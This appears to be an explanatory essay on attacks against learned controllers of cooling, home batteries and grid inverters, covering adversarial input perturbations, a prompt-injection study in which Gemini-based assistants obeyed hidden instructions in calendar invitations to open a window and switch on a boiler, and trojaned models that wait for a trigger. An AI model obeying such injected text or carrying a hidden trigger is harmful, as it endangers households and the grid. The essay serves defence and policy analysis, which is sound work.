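Suppose a server hall must stay below 27°C. A trained policy sensibly runs the fans at 80% of full speed when the hall is at 26°C and at 40% when it is at 23°C. An intruder then subtracts three degrees from the temperature reading, so when the hall is at 26°C, the policy receives 23°C and slows the fans to 40%. If the hall then warms by one degree in five minutes, it reaches the limit while the reading shows 24°C.

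The policy has worked exactly as it did in testing, so examining the model would reveal no fault. An ordinary thermostat would have made the same mistake. A learned policy has a further weakness. It combines many inputs, so small changes to several of them can reverse a decision even if each change looks harmless.

The attacker's problem is to find the list of changes η that leads to the worst action:

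minimise Q(s, π(s + η)), where no entry of η is larger than δ

The policy chooses its action from the false observation s + η, but the result depends on the true condition s. The limit δ keeps η small. An attacker who knows the model can solve for η approximately with the fast gradient sign method or with many smaller steps. One false input to a forecaster causes one bad forecast, but its effects on a controller can build up. If a controller wrongly empties a battery at noon, the battery has no charge left for the evening, even if the evening readings are true.

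### Experiments on voltage and battery control

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested such attacks on a simulated local grid with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. A learned controller set the solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators once an hour, aiming to keep every voltage within 5% of normal while wasting little power. Over 50 simulated days without an attack, the controller allowed 650 voltage violations.

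The attacker knew the controller completely and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage. Chung and Zhang trained two more controllers on falsified readings, one for each attack method. The table shows the number of violations under attack.

| Controller's training | Fast gradient sign attack | Attack in 20 smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| True readings only | 3,000 | 5,437 |
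| Includes fast gradient sign attacks | 0 | 257 |
| Includes attacks in smaller steps | 0 | 0 |

Training on the stronger attack therefore protected the controller against both. This controller also earned a slightly higher reward than the original when nobody attacked. The one-step attack reduced the original controller's reward more than the stepwise attack did but caused fewer violations, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous to the grid.

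The experiment is less convincing as a picture of a hidden attack. A change of 10% moves any reading within the permitted 5% band outside it, and 44% of the false readings in the stepwise attack had changed by the full 10%. An operator would see widespread voltage alarms, although they might not realise the readings were false. The original controller was also fairly weak, with 650 violations before any attack, so some of the improvement may come from better training in general. Chung and Zhang tested the controllers against attacks of the same strength and kind as those in training, so an intruder who replayed old readings might do better.

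Broda-Milian and colleagues examined how small a change to a controller's inputs could do harm. Their simulated controller charged and discharged one building's battery, using 31 inputs such as weather, electricity prices and the building's consumption. The data came from a study of real homes in California. With true inputs, a controller that chose among 20 fixed settings cut electricity consumption by 12% compared with having no controller.

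An attack designed to cause any wrong action changed about 99% of this controller's choices but raised consumption only to between 0.91 and 0.93, because most of the wrong actions were close to the right ones, such as charging slightly faster. When the attacker aimed for the worst action at every step, consumption rose to 3.27, but this required changing the temperature readings by several degrees each time, which a person could easily notice.

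The researchers then devised an attack between these two. It divides the possible actions into charging and discharging, and searches for small input changes that switch the controller's choice from one group to the other. They also tested a second controller, which could choose any charging rate instead of a fixed setting.

| Controller and attack | Decisions reversed | Consumption compared with no controller |
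|---|---|---|
| Any rate, ordinary attack | 27% | 1.02 |
| Any rate, attack aimed at reversal | 95.7% | 1.24 |
| 20 fixed settings, ordinary attack | 4.2% | 0.89 |
| 20 fixed settings, attack aimed at reversal | 26.1% | 0.96 |

Even when the controller with fixed settings was under attack, the building used less electricity than it would have without the controller. Restricting the controller's choice of actions therefore gave considerable protection.

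A version of the attack with smaller changes to the data did less harm, but its false data were hard to distinguish from real data. About 98% of the differences between one false observation and the next stayed within the range of the genuine data. An attacker who did not know the controller could train a copy on its past inputs and actions, but then needed larger changes to have a similar effect.

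These results come from one simulated battery, and the attacker could change most of the controller's inputs, including the weather forecasts. In a real home, some of those inputs come from the vendor's servers and others from a meter in the garage, so the attacker would need access to both.

### Learned attackers

In both studies, the learned controller is the target. In the liquid-mixing experiment that Pasikhani and colleagues describe in *Baiting AI*, the learned agent instead attacks neural-network detectors and an ordinary PLC, so the experiment does not show whether a learned controller would resist false readings.

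The damage was slow and might look like ordinary wear. In validation tests, the attack made the valves and other actuators run 7.9% more cycles and cut the plant's output by 4.1%.

The attacker practised in a simulated copy of the plant before the team tried the attack on real equipment. An intruder at a water plant might find such a copy hard to build, because no two plants are quite alike. But a home battery manufacturer sells the same product to everyone, so an attacker can buy a battery and practise on it for months without alerting anybody.

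Attackers can also use devices they already control to disturb others. *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022) describes simulations in which a hostile device repeatedly raised and lowered the local voltage. Nearby honest devices tried to correct the voltage but began to oscillate at the same rhythm, which made the swings larger. A learning attacker worked out the step size of the honest devices' control scheme and used it to make the attack more effective.

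A learned controller can also help defend against attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020) simulates an attacker who takes over between 15% and 50% of the solar inverters at each point in a network. A trained controller uses the remaining inverters to steady the voltage. In the morning those inverters have enough spare capacity, but at midday the controller has to reduce their solar output to free capacity for the correction.

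### Prompt injection against a home assistant

An AI assistant can operate a boiler without any training on boilers, because it interprets the user's request and calls a program that controls the boiler. An attacker who can get text into the assistant's input may therefore be able to operate the boiler too.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini by sending emails and calendar invitations that contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant read the instructions along with the rest of the text and followed them. The researchers used this method to open a window and switch on a boiler in an apartment. Most of the 14 attacks they demonstrated, such as deleting appointments or revealing emails, had no physical effect.

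The attacks required no knowledge of the model's parameters and no special computer. Most needed only an ordinary question from the user. This made them much easier to carry out than the attacks in the voltage and battery experiments, where the attacker had to falsify sensor data. The researchers tested only their own accounts and devices, so the study does not show how often such an attack would succeed against the public. They rated opening a window as severe because a burglar could climb in, and switching on a boiler as moderate.

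Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 attacks, but it added several defences before they published. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains how these defences work. Separate models look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them. Added text reminds the assistant to stick to the user's task. The assistant must also ask the user to confirm risky actions.

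Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures lower the risks, most of which were high or critical, to medium at most. Confirmation is probably the most dependable of them for physical devices, because it does not rely on recognising the attack. It works less well if the assistant asks so often that people agree without reading. Google acknowledged in a later post that a company cannot fix indirect prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

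### One hundred thousand batteries

False data sent to one home battery's controller might waste a few dollars of electricity. The danger to others comes from the number of batteries that the same model controls. If 100,000 batteries can each charge or discharge at 10 kW, together they can supply 1 GW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor. If a false price or weather forecast made all of them switch from full discharge to full charge, grid operators would have to cover a 2 GW shortfall.

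In July 2025, companies in California ran a test on almost this scale. pv magazine USA's *100,000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 home batteries delivered an average of 535 megawatts (MW) between 7 and 9 p.m., or about 5 kilowatts each. The simple sum therefore overstates what such a fleet delivers for two hours, though a short burst could be larger. Sunrun controlled two-thirds of the batteries and Tesla one-third. If the two companies' batteries performed alike, an intruder in Sunrun's system could have affected about 357 MW.

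Kraken's 1.7 GW also overstates the load the company could switch at once. It comes to about 6.3 kilowatts per device, close to the full power of a typical home charger, but many cars are away from home or already full at any given moment.

Grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, so losing 1 GW doesn't necessarily cause a blackout. But Broda-Milian and colleagues cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of demand could start a cascade of failures by switching that demand at the right moment. In a grid with 20 GW of demand, 5% is 1 GW.

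North American grid rules mostly don't cover such a fleet. They generally apply to a generator on the high-voltage network if its capacity exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and to a plant if its generators together exceed 75 MVA. A 10-kilowatt battery is about 2,000 times too small for the first limit and 7,500 times for the second. Devices in different homes don't count together toward the 75 MVA limit, even if they share a model, because the limit applies to generators at one plant. FERC's 2026 finding about shared control concerned registered operators, and a homeowner is not one.

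### What product, building and consumer law cover

Other laws still apply to these devices and the buildings they are in, but each covers a different part of the problem.

| Type of rule | What it covers | What it generally omits |
|---|---|---|
| Product security law, such as the Cyber Resilience Act | Passwords, updates and known vulnerabilities | How well a learned controller withstands false readings |
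| Electrical safety and grid connection standards | Fire, shock and how one inverter reacts to abnormal voltage | Thousands of inverters that follow the same bad instruction |
| Building and fire codes | Ventilation, wiring and where a battery may be installed | Changes to the software after the inspection |
| Consumer and liability law | Misleading claims, faulty goods and compensation for damage | Prevention of a blackout to which each device contributed very little |

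Britain's product security rules, for example, have banned common default passwords on connected consumer devices since 2024. That would stop some of the methods used against water utilities in 2026. But opening the window in the Gemini experiment didn't require guessing a password, so a product could comply with the ban and still be vulnerable to that attack.

A building inspector can likewise check only that a ventilation system supplies enough fresh air on the day of the visit. If the vendor installs a new control policy a month later, the system may run the same fans and ducts differently. The owner normally has no duty to arrange another inspection for a software update.

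A learned controller that only saves energy would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, unless its failure could endanger health or safety. That test is easier to apply to a smoke-control system in one building than to a charging model whose failure would be harmless in any single home but might not be across many.

Grid operators may not know how a fleet of devices will behave. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the rules for that country's electricity market, reports in *Energy market gets clear vision* that the market had no way to predict how small batteries and other flexible devices would respond to daily price changes. This made the grid harder and more expensive to run. The commission's reforms let virtual power plants compete directly with power stations. The reforms are about efficiency, not security, but better forecasts of a fleet's normal behaviour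 could also help an operator notice unusual behaviour.

### The argument for lighter rules

Treating every home battery like a power station would make little sense. If a false reading empties a 20 kilowatt-hour battery at the wrong time, and electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, the owner loses about $6. A warehouse that gets too warm may lose some food, but staff will usually notice and turn up the cooling. Data-centre servers typically slow down or shut down before heat destroys them.

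Strict rules would also be expensive relative to the benefits. Sunrun pays California owners up to $150 per battery for each season it can draw on the battery. A yearly security inspection at $150 per home would cancel out that payment and total $15 million across 100,000 homes. Many owners would leave the programme, and the grid would lose a source of power on hot evenings.

Vendors can also correct mistakes quickly. Google changed its assistant remotely for all users within a few months of the researchers' report. An electricity company that must authorise and document each change to a protected system would find that difficult.

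These reasons support light rules for individual devices, but they apply much less well to the company that controls the fleet. A failure there could affect a gigawatt, and the channel that delivers quick corrections could also deliver a poisoned update to every home overnight. One audit of the company would cost far less than 100,000 inspections. Legislators could base the threshold on the total power that one company or model can switch. That would cover the largest fleets without burdening a shop that has one learned thermostat.

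### Limits on actions, backup controllers and staggered updates

The most direct defence is to restrict what the model can do. In the arrangement Google DeepMind (2018) described for Google's data centres, the model runs in the cloud and sends instructions to the local control system, which checks them against its own limits before acting. If the model breaks a safety limit, the system automatically returns to a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to the ordinary rules at any time, and the system makes the change gradually.

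Such limits can work without detecting the attack, but only if they are tight enough. In the server hall, a fan speed of 40% is a normal setting, so a check that allowed anything from 30% to 100% would let the bad instruction through. The engineers could add a rule that the fans must run at 60% or more whenever a separate thermometer shows over 25°C, so that the intruder would have to falsify that thermometer's reading as well.

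Tighter limits reduce the savings. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 60% uses more than three times as much power as one at 40%. A minimum speed that always applied would waste much of the energy the model was installed to save. A limit that depends on the separate thermometer uses extra energy only when the hall is warm.

A simple backup controller takes over when a check fails. For cooling, it could be a thermostat. For a home battery, it could be a fixed timetable that charges at night and keeps some energy in reserve. The controller needs to run on the device so it still works if the vendor's servers are down or under attack. The backup for an assistant is an ordinary wall switch and a boiler with its own temperature limit.

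The backup can itself cause trouble if a whole fleet switches to it at once. If 100,000 batteries discharging at full power all return to their timetable in the same second, the grid loses 1 GW. Limits on each device do not prevent this, because every battery stays within its normal range. Each device should therefore wait a random time before switching. If the switches are spread over ten minutes, the grid loses about 100 MW a minute, which gives other power stations time to respond.

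The combined effect of many small devices is also an issue in normal operation. According to PG&E's *Power to the People*, the batteries in the California test started at exactly 7 p.m., which was possible because the grid operator expected them. Since 2022, Britain has required new home car chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before changing their load. Few other rules address the combined effect so directly. The delay protects the grid only if an intruder in the vendor's system cannot switch it off remotely.

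Vendors can introduce updates in stages for the same reason. A company with 100,000 batteries might send a new model to 1,000 homes, then to 10,000, and then to the rest. A fault in the first stage could affect at most 10 MW. During each stage, the company would compare the updated batteries' behaviour with that of batteries still on the old version. It would preferably use the electricity supplier's meters for this, because an intruder who controls the batteries could falsify the data they report.

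A staged rollout would reveal a model that misbehaves immediately, but a trojaned model could wait for a trigger that appears only after the last stage. The company could limit the damage by permanently dividing the fleet into, say, ten groups with separate passwords and signing keys, and by never running the same version in all of them. One stolen key would then give an intruder control of 100 MW instead of 1 GW. The vendor would have to maintain several versions and delay some improvements. Urgent security fixes would also need a faster release route, which the company would have to guard especially carefully.
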